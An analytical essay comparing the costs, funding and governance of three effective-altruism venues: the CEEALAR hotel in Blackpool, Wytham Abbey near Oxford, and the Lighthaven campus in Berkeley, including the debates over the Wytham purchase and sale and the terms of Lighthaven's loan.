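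While rooms are vacant, a proposal only has to match GiveDirectly, and the bar rises as the building fills. But the building has often been far from full. Occupancy averaged 56% in the year to October 2024, against a target of 80%, according to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024). The committee therefore had little reason to raise the bar, although the trustees blamed the empty rooms partly on a shortage of money. The comparison with GiveDirectly is also largely guesswork when the proposal is to study machine learning for six months.

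Staff do much of their selection after people arrive. They offer short first stays, watch how residents work and ask for evidence of progress before extending a stay. A funder who pays a year's grant in advance cannot easily do this.

### What a resident costs

Colbourn's 2018 budget was £5,700 per resident per year with 16 residents, including a £30 weekly allowance. The charity now puts the cost at under £1,100 a month, or under £13,200 a year.

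For comparison, Colbourn estimated in 2018 that a frugal person could live in London on £15,000 a year. In 2023 the hotel's operations manager estimated that a grant to an independent researcher cost about three times as much as a place in Blackpool. He made this estimate while answering questions on Colbourn's Manifund fundraising page, *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*.

Part of the saving comes from paying residents very little. The charity spent £2,994 on stipends in the year to October 2023, less than two people would have received at Colbourn's original £30 a week. Most residents must have used savings or other income for anything beyond bed and board, whereas a research grant usually replaces a salary. The hotel is still cheap, but the difference in total cost is smaller than the threefold difference in cost to the donor.

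The charity spent £196,162 that year, including £83,469 on wages, £22,056 on repairs and £21,828 on energy. Much of this must be paid even when rooms are empty, so the cost per resident depends heavily on occupancy. If the two buildings have about 29 places (the original 17 plus 70%), 56% occupancy means about 16 residents. Spending in the year to October 2024 was £165,577, or roughly £860 per resident per month. At 80% occupancy, the same total would be about £600 per resident per month, though food for the extra residents would add something.

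The buildings are a small part of the cost. At 5%, the forgone return on the £177,000 that Colbourn paid for both is £8,850 a year, or about £46 per resident per month. The charity's running costs over the four years to October 2024 were £706,000, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*. So R matters far more here than P or S in the venue cost formula.

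### Evidence on results

In 2023, the hotel's operations manager estimated that at least half of the roughly 200 past guests staff knew something about were still working on EA causes. He thought at least a third of those could not have started or continued without the hotel, and that about ten were in high-impact roles, including an engineer at Google DeepMind.

Taken at face value, this means the hotel had made the difference for at least 33 people. If it had spent around £150,000 a year for five years, that comes to about £23,000 per person. This would be good value if it led to a career in AI safety but poor value if it led only to a few extra months of unpaid research, and the estimate does not distinguish between these outcomes. The manager apologised for the lack of concrete data. Staff had lost touch with many former guests during the pandemic, and those they could still trace may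 well have been the more successful ones.

CEEALAR had hosted 66 grantees in 2025 by November, 36% more than the year before. It reported that residents were 106% more productive than they would have been elsewhere, and that 89% thought the hotel had more impact than EA Global, the movement's main conference series.

These figures are weak evidence. Before they leave, residents fill in a survey, the *End of Stay Report*, and CEEALAR tells them in its introduction that their answers help persuade funders. People who have just received months of free lodging have reason to answer generously, and they cannot observe how productive they would have been elsewhere. Comparing residents with applicants whom the charity narrowly rejected would be more informative. CEEALAR planned to follow up its alumni after 6, 12 and 24 months, which would at least show whether the effects last.

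Some achievements are easier to check. Several residents won places on MATS, an outside mentoring programme, after studying at the hotel, though they might have got in anyway. Staff think the hotel probably made the most difference to ML4Good, which runs machine learning bootcamps. The organisers of its UK project met in Blackpool and ran the project with CEEALAR's support. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, which by December 2025 had a grant to run 18 bootcamps over 18 months. If the founders would not otherwise have met, ML4Good could justify a large part of the hotel's cost. Colbourn hoped for successes like this, but one case cannot show how often they happen.

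The trustees aim for 50% of grantees to develop careers of public benefit, which can include further study and internships. In their annual reports, they call this rate achievable but do not state the actual rate.

### Repeated shortages of money

Few donors have been willing to support the hotel for long. Early on, more than 50 people besides Colbourn together gave about £36,000. SFF later became the largest donor and had given over $80,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* page. The charity's income has since risen and fallen with a few large grants.

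| Year to 31 October | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £214,224 | £211,632 |
| 2022 | £154,646 | £132,763 |
| 2023 | £184,507 | £196,162 |
| 2024 | £284,498 | £165,577 |

In late 2023 SFF turned down CEEALAR's application, which left the charity with less than four months' money (CEEALAR, 2023). Colbourn promised to match up to £25,000 of donations, partly to find out whether anyone else thought the project worth funding. He added that he would probably keep it open until May even if donors did not use up the match, so some of their gifts may have replaced his money instead of adding to it.

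The charity had just over a month's money left when the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made an emergency grant. The EA Infrastructure Fund then paid for another full year, and CEEALAR (2024) announced that it had about a year and a half of funding. SFF gave again in 2024. The charity devoted its outreach and programme from September to December 2024 to AI safety, while still considering applicants from other fields.

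Outside grantmakers have both rejected and rescued the hotel. Their decisions are some evidence of its quality, since they had less reason than its staff to think well of it. But SFF also turned down many other projects in 2023, when EA money was scarce, so it may have refused the hotel more because it had raised its standards than because it thought less of the hotel.

In July 2025 Colbourn stepped down as director to campaign for a pause in advanced AI development. Attila Ujvari, who had worked in operations and led healthcare teams for the US Army, became CEEALAR's first paid, full-time director. The change made the charity less dependent on its founder's unpaid work but added a salary to its costs.

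In August 2025 the trustees thought they had enough money to last until mid-2026. By November the charity had only enough for about four months, and the original roof of its 19th-century building was in danger of collapse. Repairs would cost £30,000, almost a quarter of what Colbourn had paid for the hotel. The charity put its full budget for 2026 at £270,000 and its funding gap at £330,000, which it described as about 90% of the budget even though it is more than the whole budget. The charity had raised $3,226 of its $150,000 goal on Manifund.

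### The arguments over the model

When Colbourn announced the hotel, an early critic predicted that it would attract mainly people whose projects other donors had rejected, because promising founders could get grants and live in London or Oxford, where they would meet more useful people. A supporter answered that EA Grants, a funding scheme at the time, had turned down 95% of applicants, and that some of those rejected must have been worth backing. CEEALAR still argues that funders favour people with credentials and overlook others with as much potential.

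Both sides could be right. If good judges reject most applicants, the rejected ones will be weaker on average, but a few may still succeed. The hotel's low cost lets it accept more failures for each success. This only helps if the staff can recognise progress. Their daily contact with residents makes that easier, but it may also make them reluctant to send people home.

A more practical objection is that the hotel is remote. Blackpool is three to four hours from London by train, and Austin Chen of Manifund, who gave money to the project, complained that it was too far for people from the San Francisco Bay Area to visit. The operations manager had argued in 2023 that many guests came from places much further from London than Blackpool is. David Moss, who lived in the town for just over a year, largely because of the hotel, said he would prefer Blackpool to London even if they cost the same.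 Quiet surroundings probably suit someone writing or studying better than someone looking for a job or a co-founder.

The low budget has also harmed staff. According to the operations manager, most of the hotel's serious failures had affected staff rather than guests, and burnout was a recurring problem. The cost per resident has therefore been low partly because employees were overworked and the director was unpaid.

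Ujvari's plans for 2026 included a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people and two hackathons of one to two weeks each. CEEALAR argued that funders find a programme with a curriculum and measurable outcomes easier to assess than free housing for people who direct their own work. One supporter objected that the movement already had plenty of fellowships, and that the hotel was valuable because it gave people time without making them perform for funders. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, welcomed the idea of a similar programme in Blackpool and offered to help. CEEALAR said it would also keep open-ended residencies. The hotel had about 20 residents at a time in 2025 and perhaps 29 places, so it could house most of a fellowship cohort in rooms that would otherwise be empty.

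## Wytham Abbey: a £15 million manor house bought for workshops and sold at a loss

In April 2022 Effective Ventures (EV) bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house about three miles from Oxford, as a venue for workshops and conferences. The house dates from 1480 and has a Grade I listing, the highest level of protection for historic buildings in England. It cost just under £15 million, most of which came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). EV closed the venue after two years and sold the house in November 2025 for £6 million.

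EV lost about three times as much buying and reselling the house as it spent on running it. In Blackpool, running costs mattered more to the total cost than the building did.

### From grant to sale

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy commits the money |
| 1 April 2022 | EV completes the purchase |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses |
| December 2022 | Critics attack the purchase on Twitter and the Effective Altruism Forum |
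| March 2024 | EV's board decides to close the venue and sell the house |
| End of April 2024 | The venue's funding runs out and it closes |
| Summer 2024 | EV markets the house at the price it paid |
| 2025 | EV cuts the guide price to about £6 million |
| 11 November 2025 | EV completes the sale |

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former mathematician on EV's board, started the project. He raised the money and asked the other trustees to make EV the project's fiscal sponsor. He later argued that EV had never chosen the house over a better use of its funds. He said the funder had given the money only for this purpose, and another organization would probably have taken it if EV had refused, so only the funder could have spent it differently.

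Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to buy, renovate and run the house. They totalled £17,324,697 according to Good Ventures, or about $23.2 million at the time, which left about £2.3 million after the purchase. Cotton-Barratt and his wife also committed to paying a small part of the cost, to show that they were willing to risk their own money. Open Philanthropy and EV agreed in advance that they would review the venue and that EV would sell it if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives. EV could then keep the proceeds for its own operations, and Open Philanthropy expected them to replace some of its later grants.

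In its first full year, the venue hosted about 30 workshops and conferences, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). The staff also obtained permission to change the building's use and repaired its electrics, heating, drainage and fire safety systems. They planned about 40 events for the following year but held about 20 before the venue closed, according to the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

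EV first tried to sell the house for what it had paid, but cut the price after property advisers told the board that the market had weakened badly since 2022. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) gives the sale price as £6 million, while Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives it as £5.95 million. Civil Society published its article in February 2026, after the accounts appeared, and some later reports wrongly date the sale to that month.

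FTX did not pay for the house, though that headline has also encouraged people to believe it did, which is a more serious mistake. Civil Society itself describes the £17 million as non-crypto support. It was easy to connect FTX with the house because EV had received FTX money for other projects, and the public row over Wytham began only weeks after FTX collapsed.

FTX influenced the purchase indirectly. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, later explained that FTX's huge commitments had made money look plentiful and lowered his own organisation's bar for funding. Open Philanthropy might well have refused to buy a manor house if it had not expected FTX to pay for so much else.

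### The case for a permanent venue

Cotton-Barratt wanted to copy specialist research centres. The best workshops of his doctoral years had been at Oberwolfach, a mathematics centre funded by the German government, and a later meeting he attended at the Brocher Foundation, on the ethics of measuring disease, had been very productive. Researchers at such places can spend several days on unfinished ideas while permanent staff look after the rooms and meals. He hoped Wytham would do the same for people asking what is most important to do in the world.

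He bought the house mainly because he expected it to lead to good workshops that nobody would otherwise have organised. For events that would happen anyway, his estimates ranged from a moderate saving to a slight extra cost compared with renting venues.

He looked for houses with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford, and visited the three he found for sale. Two of them, priced at about £6 million and £9 million, each had roughly 20,000 square feet and a single large room for at most 40 people, which would have had to serve for both meals and meetings. Both needed building work that he expected to cost millions of pounds and probably take years, and he pointed out that a later buyer might not pay extra for the renovations. Wytham, the third, had 27,000 square feet and several rooms that could hold more than 40 people, and was easier to reach from Oxford.

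Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme for attracting people to longtermist work, investigated the grant. Her team judged grants by how many promising people they would lead into such careers per dollar. It had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in the field, and many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them, especially those where newcomers met people already working in the field full-time.

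The survey is reasonable evidence that events matter, although it reached people the field had already attracted. It is much weaker evidence for buying a house, because most of those events presumably took place in rented rooms. Zabel's arguments for owning a venue were practical. Good venues were often booked far in advance. Organisers sometimes discovered a building's faults after an event had started and had to move everyone. They also lost time learning each new layout and finding local suppliers. Cheaper venues further away put off busy professionals. Renting near the main EA centres often cost $30,000 to $100,000 an event, though small student events cost nearer $10,000.

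Open Philanthropy believed at the time that it had more money than good projects and too few staff to assess proposals. It was experimenting with approving proposals by default if they were ready to start and didn't need enormous sums. A £15 million house passed this test because EV could resell it. Zabel's team treated the amount at stake as in the low millions of dollars. They knew they might lose money overall, but thought they were unlikely to lose most of it.

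Open Philanthropy also had doubts, which it discussed with Cotton-Barratt. He did not plan to manage the venue himself, and repairs and upkeep might take far more time and money than he forecast. The purchase was moving fast, and nobody had worked out in enough detail which events would use the house. Open Philanthropy was willing to accept these risks because the house could be resold. Cotton-Barratt later conceded that he had underestimated staff and maintenance costs, and that there had been somewhat fewer excellent events than he had hoped.

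### What the house cost

EV had recorded the house in its accounts at £14.98 million and sold it for just under £9 million less, a loss of 60%. At the exchange rate of the original grants, that is about $12 million, several times what Zabel's team had thought was at stake. The write-down in the accounts is slightly smaller (£8.6 million), mainly because EV had already charged some depreciation.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) spent £1.99 million on the project in the year to June 2023 and £1.12 million in the year to June 2024. In the third year, when the house stood empty, it spent another £0.34 million, not counting the write-down. Adding these figures to the house's fall in value would count about £0.45 million of depreciation twice. Without that depreciation, repairs and running costs came to about £3.0 million over the three years.

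The venue cost formula then gives the following total. Events generally used the house free, so hire income is set at zero.

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Purchase | 14.98 |
| Repairs and running costs, July 2022 to June 2025 | 3.0 |
| Less sale price | −6.0 |
| **Cost before forgone return** | **12.0** |
| Forgone return on the purchase price at 5% simple interest | 2.7 |
| **Net cost** | **14.7** |

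This slightly understates the cost, because it leaves out selling fees and the running costs for a few months at each end.

The venue held about 50 events in its two full financial years, at a cost of about £240,000 each, or £290,000 including the forgone return. Zabel's range for rented venues is equivalent to about £22,000 to £75,000 an event. The comparison is a little unfair to Wytham because its costs included a chef, events staff and one-off repairs that rent might not cover. But even at £75,000 an event, EV would have needed to replace about 160 rented events to recover £12.0 million, and holding more events would have increased the running costs.

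Even if EV had recovered the full purchase price, the house would have cost about £60,000 per event, or £114,000 including the return the money could have earned elsewhere. It would have needed to host many more events, in a stable property market, to compete with renting on cost alone.

The largest error was the assumption about resale. Open Philanthropy was right that a charity can recover money from a building, but it treated the resale value as much more certain than it was. One defender of the purchase had written on the forum that EV should get back at least half its money even in the worst market, but it got back 40%. A critic had warned that expensive houses are harder to sell than ordinary ones and leave a charity with too much of its wealth in a single asset. A Grade I listed manor house has few possible buyers, and an owner that wants its money back for other work may not be able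 to wait for one.

The cheaper houses look better in hindsight. If the £6 million house had also lost 60% of its value, the loss would have been £3.6 million. EV could then have spent more than £5 million on renovations, and recovered none of it, without losing more than it did at Wytham. On the same assumptions, it could have spent about £3.6 million renovating the £9 million house. But either house might still have been under renovation when FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding.

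### Why Open Philanthropy stopped paying

Max Daniel evaluated the venue for Open Philanthropy when its funding was running out. He looked for three kinds of benefit:

- Savings on events that would have gone ahead anyway. Their organisers no longer had to pay for a venue.
- Events that would not otherwise have happened, for example because the organisers had no time to find a venue or arrange the catering.
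- Better events. A quiet house where people stayed overnight might lead to deeper conversations, and some meetings might otherwise have been shorter or non-residential.

He concluded that the venue's past running costs alone were clearly more than Open Philanthropy would now pay for these benefits. Based on EV's accounts, running costs excluding depreciation were about £61,000 an event in the first full year, including the repairs, and £48,000 in the second. Daniel thought the benefits would have comfortably exceeded the costs by the bar that applied before November 2022. The grant was made under a policy of defaulting to yes, so it is unsurprising that it missed the new bar, as many other longtermist grants from the same period would have.

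Whether to keep funding the house was a closer decision, because costs might fall and the events might improve, but Daniel was not optimistic enough to recommend more money. The number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited the kinds of event the house suited, and some organisations did not want to be associated with it.

If Open Philanthropy stopped paying the running costs, EV could have looked for another funder and kept the house, so Daniel considered separately whether it was worth leaving so much money in the building. He compared likely returns on property and shares, estimated the rent EV was giving up, and asked whether money meant for reducing catastrophic risks was underinvested in assets of this kind. He concluded that holding the house would cost more than any realistic new funder could make up for.

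His public explanation contained no figures, but a rough version of the calculation is possible from EV's accounts. At a 5% return, tying up £15 million in a house means forgoing £750,000 a year. Adding that to the second year's running costs gives about £86,000 for each of 20 events. But the house was worth closer to £6 million, so the forgone return was nearer £300,000 a year and the cost about £63,000 an event. A lower sale price weakens the case for selling to free the capital. At £63,000 an event, Wytham was in the upper part of Zabel's range for rented venues, although its roof also needed repairs, for which EV had hoped to find conservation grants.

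When EV announced the sale, it said that waiting for the market to recover would have meant speculating on property, and that it preferred to put its energy into charitable projects. Cotton-Barratt was less sure about closing the venue. His best guess was that funding it for two more years would look unwise by 2026 but wise by the early 2030s, once the team had more experience and a larger field was producing more good events. He accepted that he could easily be wrong, and that rapid progress in AI might leave too little time for those benefits to arrive.

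### The dispute over reputation

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which was running its own venue in Berkeley, did not believe that cost-effectiveness explained the sale. He thought Open Philanthropy and EV were trying to protect their image, which he called "antithetical to the principles of Effective Altruism". He argued that if a funder would abandon projects under public pressure, any large enough online crowd could attack other useful organisations in the same way. He also predicted that the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss, and it did sell at a huge loss after about 18 months empty.

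Habryka clarified that he mainly objected to closing the venue while EV looked for a buyer. The accounts partly support his objection. Wytham still cost about £190,000 a year when empty, so holding events there during the search would have added less than £800,000, or about £39,000 for each of 20 events. That is a moderate price if most of the events would not otherwise have happened, but poor value if the organisers would have rented somewhere cheaper. Frequent residential workshops could also have made the house harder to show to buyers.

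Daniel denied that image had determined his recommendation. He ranked it among the ten most important considerations but outside the top three, and his main concern about it was that some organisations might avoid the venue. Cotton-Barratt disagreed with parts of the decision, but he also understood that it had resulted from a proper cost-benefit analysis.

Yet Daniel conceded that a more favourable analysis might not have saved the house. In that case, he would have spent more time considering the wider damage to EV and effective altruism, which he guessed was a moderately strong reason against further funding. He also expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, or Moskovitz and Tuna, to examine a positive recommendation more closely than usual, which probably affected how hard he looked for ways to rescue the project.

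Berger had published his own regrets shortly before. He wished he had objected when the grant was first proposed. He had considered only the risk to Open Philanthropy, and had missed how "something that could be parodied as an 'effective altruist castle'" would harm people who had nothing to do with it. He did not think making a grant that later fell below the bar was a serious mistake, since a funder that never does so is probably spending too cautiously. But he now wanted a higher bar for anything that might look extravagant.

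Running costs and a higher funding bar are enough to explain why Open Philanthropy stopped paying, so Habryka was probably wrong about what decided the matter. He was right that the funder now gave more weight to reputation. By 2024 Wytham was below the funding bar, and it would have needed to be clearly above it to keep its funding.

The participants also disagreed about how much reputation should count. One commenter argued that a group trying to do good must consider anything that affects its ability to do so, including scandals. Another pointed out that staff who had lost their funding were having to defend a manor house, while the donors were free to dissociate from it. Habryka replied that worrying about appearances gives people the wrong incentives and makes it harder to think honestly. Cotton-Barratt suggested that reputation might reasonably change a minor decision but should not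 drive a central one. Berger's position fits that distinction, since he regarded the Wytham grant as marginal.

Nobody has published an estimate of the donations or recruits that the movement lost because of the house, so neither side of this debate can compare that damage with the value of 50 events.

### Bad optics or bad judgement

Some critics objected to calling the problem "optics", because the word suggested that an irrational public had misunderstood a sound decision. They thought the public had reacted sensibly, because outsiders should become more suspicious of how an organisation is run when it spends a great deal on something its own members will enjoy and justifies it with unpublished calculations. Habryka answered that whether Wytham was a vanity project depended on whether it was cost-effective, but outsiders could not judge that without the calculations.

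Cotton-Barratt's first public explanation did little to satisfy critics. One said he could have written almost the same words about a house costing £1.5 million or £150 million. Critics found this especially troubling because effective altruism had become known for asking other charities to measure their results.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller defended the choice of a beautiful old building. He had been to about 70 conferences and believed that distinctive places attract busy people and make them take ideas more seriously, and that a building from 1480 might encourage them to think in terms of centuries. Another commenter replied that it is very easy to rationalise luxury when its benefits are so hard to measure, and that universities with castles may also have bought them for their own pleasure. A third cited Building 20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a plain building known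 for the major discoveries made there, and suggested that cheap surroundings deter people who come for the perks.

None of these examples shows what a building contributes, because Oberwolfach and MIT both attract exceptional people to begin with. Wytham's size, location and condition gave Cotton-Barratt practical reasons to prefer it to the two cheaper houses. The critics' stronger argument is that he searched too narrowly. He visited only country houses, because those were what he found for sale within 50 minutes of Oxford. Critics suggested accepting a plainer building or a longer drive. One thought a venue anywhere within 30 kilometres of the city would have been a better choice at half the price.

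Others measured the loss in lives. At $5,000 per life saved, a figure one commenter used, the difference between the purchase and sale prices equals the cost of saving about 2,400 lives. Defenders replied that the house took no money from malaria charities, because Open Philanthropy had long been able to give them more and had decided against it for separate reasons. This is a fair reply, since the money would probably have gone to another longtermist grant. But the loss was just as large, and longtermist projects were also short of money after November 2022.

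The head of a research group that had held events at Wytham pointed out that the criticism was inconsistent, since almost nobody complained when organisations rented venues, even ones that cost more per person per day. He also thought the purchase had been sensible at the time. Existential-risk work had billions of dollars committed to it but fewer than a thousand people working on it, so he thought it was reasonable to spend money to save them time. That argument depended on money staying plentiful long enough for the house to be used.

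### Zabel's seat on EV's board

Zabel investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and was also a trustee of EV, which received it. She disclosed both roles when she explained the decision on the forum in December 2022. A commenter with 12 years' experience in charities was astonished that one person could assess a grant of more than £10 million while sitting on the applicant's board. He thought people with two loyalties may make worse decisions without realising it, though he did not accuse her of bad faith. He also thought Open Philanthropy could easily have asked one of her colleagues to investigate instead.

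Her defenders compared her to an investor who joins a company's board to watch over the money. They said that she gained nothing personally from the grant, that senior colleagues had presumably reviewed it, and that what she learned as a trustee could help her judge EV's proposals. One of them argued that Open Philanthropy could waive the conflict because she was in effect its representative on the board. When the critic asked for evidence that she had joined at Open Philanthropy's request, nobody in the exchange produced any.

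The comparison with an investor works better for Open Philanthropy than for EV. A trustee must act in the charity's interests, and taking on a 15th-century house exposed EV to running costs, a possible loss and considerable hostility. Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed the project and raised its money, was also a trustee. Two members of the board therefore had a stake in the plan before the other trustees considered it. This doesn't show that they decided wrongly, but EV would have been better protected if someone unconnected with the grant had assessed the resale value and upkeep costs for it.

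EV received £39.0 million from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2023, 63% of its income. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) acknowledged in its accounts that Zabel and another trustee, Eli Rose, both worked for Open Philanthropy and had "significant influence" over some of its grants to EV's projects. Rose joined the board in February 2024 and Zabel left on 28 March, so both were trustees for most of March, when EV decided to sell the abbey.

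Open Philanthropy handled its side of that decision better. Daniel, who was not a trustee, did the evaluation, much as the critic had suggested for the original grant. EV's board formally made the final choice, but it had already agreed that the funder could ask for a sale, and refusing would have meant finding new money for the venue and offending its largest donor.

### The grant nobody announced

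The public first heard of the house from one sentence in a New Yorker article in August 2022. Few people noticed until December, when Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement, posted about it on Twitter. EV had not announced the purchase, and Open Philanthropy had not published the grant. Cotton-Barratt explained that he disliked hype and had planned to announce the venue when it was ready to take applications. Zabel said that Open Philanthropy usually published grants within three months of the first payment but had a backlog.

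These reasons are plausible, but the silence made the criticism worse. At first Cotton-Barratt said only that a dedicated grant had paid for the house and that the money was unrelated to FTX. Zabel named Open Philanthropy as the donor only after readers asked. EV's former name, the Centre for Effective Altruism, caused more confusion because it was also the name of a separate team within EV, which runs the movement's conferences and forum. Many people blamed that team, which had played no part in the purchase.

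The funders also described the purpose inconsistently. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under work on global catastrophic risks, and Good Ventures under "growing and empowering the EA community". Zabel said her team had thought of Wytham mainly as a resource for reducing existential risk, and had not considered enough how EV's sponsorship would make it look like a project of the whole movement.

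Some forum users wanted EV to publish its reasoning for every large project before critics found out about the project. Others proposed quarterly reports on income, spending and results. Opponents worried about the staff time, and one pointed out that a quarterly report would have appeared only after EV had bought the house. Announcing a property purchase in advance could also weaken the buyer's negotiating position. EV could have avoided both problems by publishing the price, the donor, the expected number of events and the assumed resale value the day it completed the purchase. Outsiders could then have questioned the resale estimate in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed.

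## Lighthaven: a Berkeley hotel bought with a donor's loan

Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs the LessWrong forum, bought the Rose Garden Inn in November 2022, seven months after Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey. The inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley, California, cost $16.5 million. Slimrock Investments, a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, lent Lightcone $20 million, which covered the price and $3.5 million of building work. Lightcone turned the hotel into a conference venue called Lighthaven. Most groups pay to use it, and in 2025 their payments covered almost nine-tenths of its costs, including loan interest.

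### Why a website team wanted a campus

Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, explained how the project began in a podcast interview, *The Deep Lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka*. His team interviewed LessWrong's main contributors about once a year. By about 2020, many of them described problems that a better website could not solve, such as finding a co-founder or a place to think hard about an idea with other people.

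In 2021 the team held a retreat for about 80 people at a ranch with five buildings around a large field. Guests could talk privately on a porch while seeing where everyone else was, and Habryka wanted a permanent venue that worked the same way. At the end he asked the guests whether they would seriously consider moving to be near a campus. He remembers 75% to 80% saying yes, though he recognised that people might be unusually keen after a year and a half in isolation.

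The team considered an island in San Francisco Bay and the Presidio, a federal park in the city, but chose Berkeley because most of the people it wanted to work with already lived nearby. It first rented a floor of a shared office building there on three-month leases, to test how a common workspace might run. The trial was a cheap way to find out whether researchers would come, but not whether outside groups would pay to hire a whole campus.

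The Rose Garden Inn was not for sale when Lightcone's staff found it in satellite images and approached the owners, according to *Lighthaven DC*, an admirer's 2026 feasibility study for a similar venue in Washington. The site already had a hotel licence, commercial zoning and a history of hosting events. A residential site would have needed a city council vote, which could have taken a year or more and ended in refusal. Lightcone completed the purchase on about 4 November, days before FTX collapsed.

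### What the loan means for each side

Lightcone pays 5% interest, or $1 million a year, none of which reduces the $20 million debt. After 20 years on these terms, it will have paid $20 million and still owe $20 million. An ordinary 30-year repayment loan at the same rate would cost about $1.3 million a year, but would leave Lightcone owning the property free of debt. Both Lightcone and the feasibility study call the $1 million interest, though some critics have taken it to be an instalment on an interest-free loan.

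Slimrock has a deed of trust over the property, which allows it to force a sale if Lightcone defaults, and an assignment of rents, which gives it a claim on the venue's income. Even so, Tallinn took more risk than a bank normally would, because he lent 21% more than the hotel cost and relied on the building work to add value.

Habryka later put the cost of renovation at $7 million to $8 million. The loan covered $3.5 million of this, and about $3 million came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy. The total includes $1.2 million for a neighbouring property, so renovating the hotel itself cost nearer $6.5 million. Habryka said this was near the top of his range of estimates because the builders found far more water damage and mould than he had expected.

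Lightcone has altered the buildings in unusual ways, so their resale value is hard to judge. Habryka thought a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay about $15 million, but he considered $20 million a fair estimate because Lightcone had shown that the site could work as an events venue. The table shows how the sale proceeds would be divided at different prices, before selling costs, if Lightcone had no other money to repay the loan.

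| Sale price | Slimrock receives | Lightcone keeps | Slimrock's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23.0 million | $20.0 million | $3.0 million | $0 |
| $20.0 million | $20.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| $15.0 million | $15.0 million | $0 | $5.0 million |
| $6.6 million | $6.6 million | $0 | $13.4 million |

The last row assumes that the property's value falls 60% below its purchase price, the same loss Effective Ventures took on Wytham. Lightcone would lose the venue and the grants it had spent on renovation, but Tallinn would bear most of the financial loss. If the price rose instead, he would still receive only his $20 million and interest. A commercial lender would charge for that risk. If it charged 7%, Tallinn's lower rate would save Lightcone $400,000 a year.

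A $20 million grant would have been more generous, since Lightcone would have paid no interest. But with a loan, Tallinn may get the money back and give it to something else. He can also be more flexible than a bank might be. For example, Lightcone postponed a full year's interest after FTX's collapse disrupted its fundraising.

Tallinn used a similar arrangement when Lightcone had to settle a claim from the FTX estate. He and an associated company provided $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, he will pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until the amount he withholds reaches $1.29 million. Lightcone does not have to repay the advance in cash, so it cannot default. But it loses half of what one of its few large funders would otherwise give, while it needs the money to stay open.

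### Who owns Lighthaven

Public records and statements name different owners. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that has run reasoning workshops, listed the property and the debt in its tax returns for 2022 through 2024. A court filing by the FTX estate names the buyer as Lightcone RG. *Lighthaven DC* names the owner as Lighthaven LLC, a company owned by Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka once wrote that one of Tallinn's companies owned all the equity.

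Most of these statements can be reconciled. Lightcone used to be part of CFAR and later became a separate charity. US tax law normally treats a company with a single owner as part of that owner, so the hotel would appear in CFAR's returns while CFAR owned the company. Lightcone RG is probably either an earlier name for Lighthaven LLC or its predecessor. The company seems to have passed from CFAR to Lightcone only after the 2024 returns, some time after Lightcone began describing the venue as its own.

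Habryka made his remark about equity when people asked whether the FTX estate might take Lighthaven. The remark is wrong if taken literally, because a lender does not own the building that secures its loan. It makes more sense as a description of who would get the money from a sale. If Lighthaven is worth about $20 million, Slimrock would receive nearly all of it. The loan did offer some protection, since other creditors would have had to wait until Slimrock had been paid.

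### The accounts for 2025

Lighthaven came fairly close to paying for itself in 2025, on the figures that Lightcone Infrastructure published in its appeal for the following year.

| Lighthaven in 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.2 |
| Costs other than interest | −2.6 |
| **Surplus before interest** | **0.6** |
| Interest for 2025 | −1.0 |
| **Gap filled by donations** | **−0.4** |

Lightcone also had to pay $1 million of interest deferred from 2024, which brought its interest payments for the year to $2 million. The venue's surplus covered $600,000 of this, and donors covered the other $1.4 million, which was 45% of everything they gave. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects needed another $1.7 million, so Lightcone needed $3.1 million from donors in all, almost exactly what it received.

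Lightcone's backup plan for paying the overdue interest was to borrow against the neighbouring property, but commercial lenders offered poor rates. Mid-year grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund made borrowing unnecessary. Since most of SFF's money comes from Tallinn, he probably supplied part of the interest that his own company received.

The feasibility study is more favourable, showing an operating profit of about $850,000 on revenue of $3.25 million. The difference is roughly equal to Lighthaven's annual property tax bill of about $300,000. Lightcone has applied for an exemption and expects a refund if it succeeds, but such applications take two to three years. Until the authorities decide, it is safer to count the tax as a cost.

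The interest rate affects the result more than the tax does. Each percentage point on a $20 million loan costs $200,000 a year. With revenue and other costs unchanged, the 2025 result would have been as follows.

| Interest rate | Annual interest | Result after property tax | Result with the tax exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.6 million | $0 | $0.3 million surplus |
| 5% | $1.0 million | $0.4 million gap | $0.1 million gap |
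| 7% | $1.4 million | $0.8 million gap | $0.5 million gap |

Lighthaven can cover its costs if the interest rate on its loan is 3%, or 4.5% if it gets the exemption. At 7%, it would need twice as much from donors as it does now. Tallinn could have closed the whole gap by charging two percentage points less, which would have cost him $400,000 a year.

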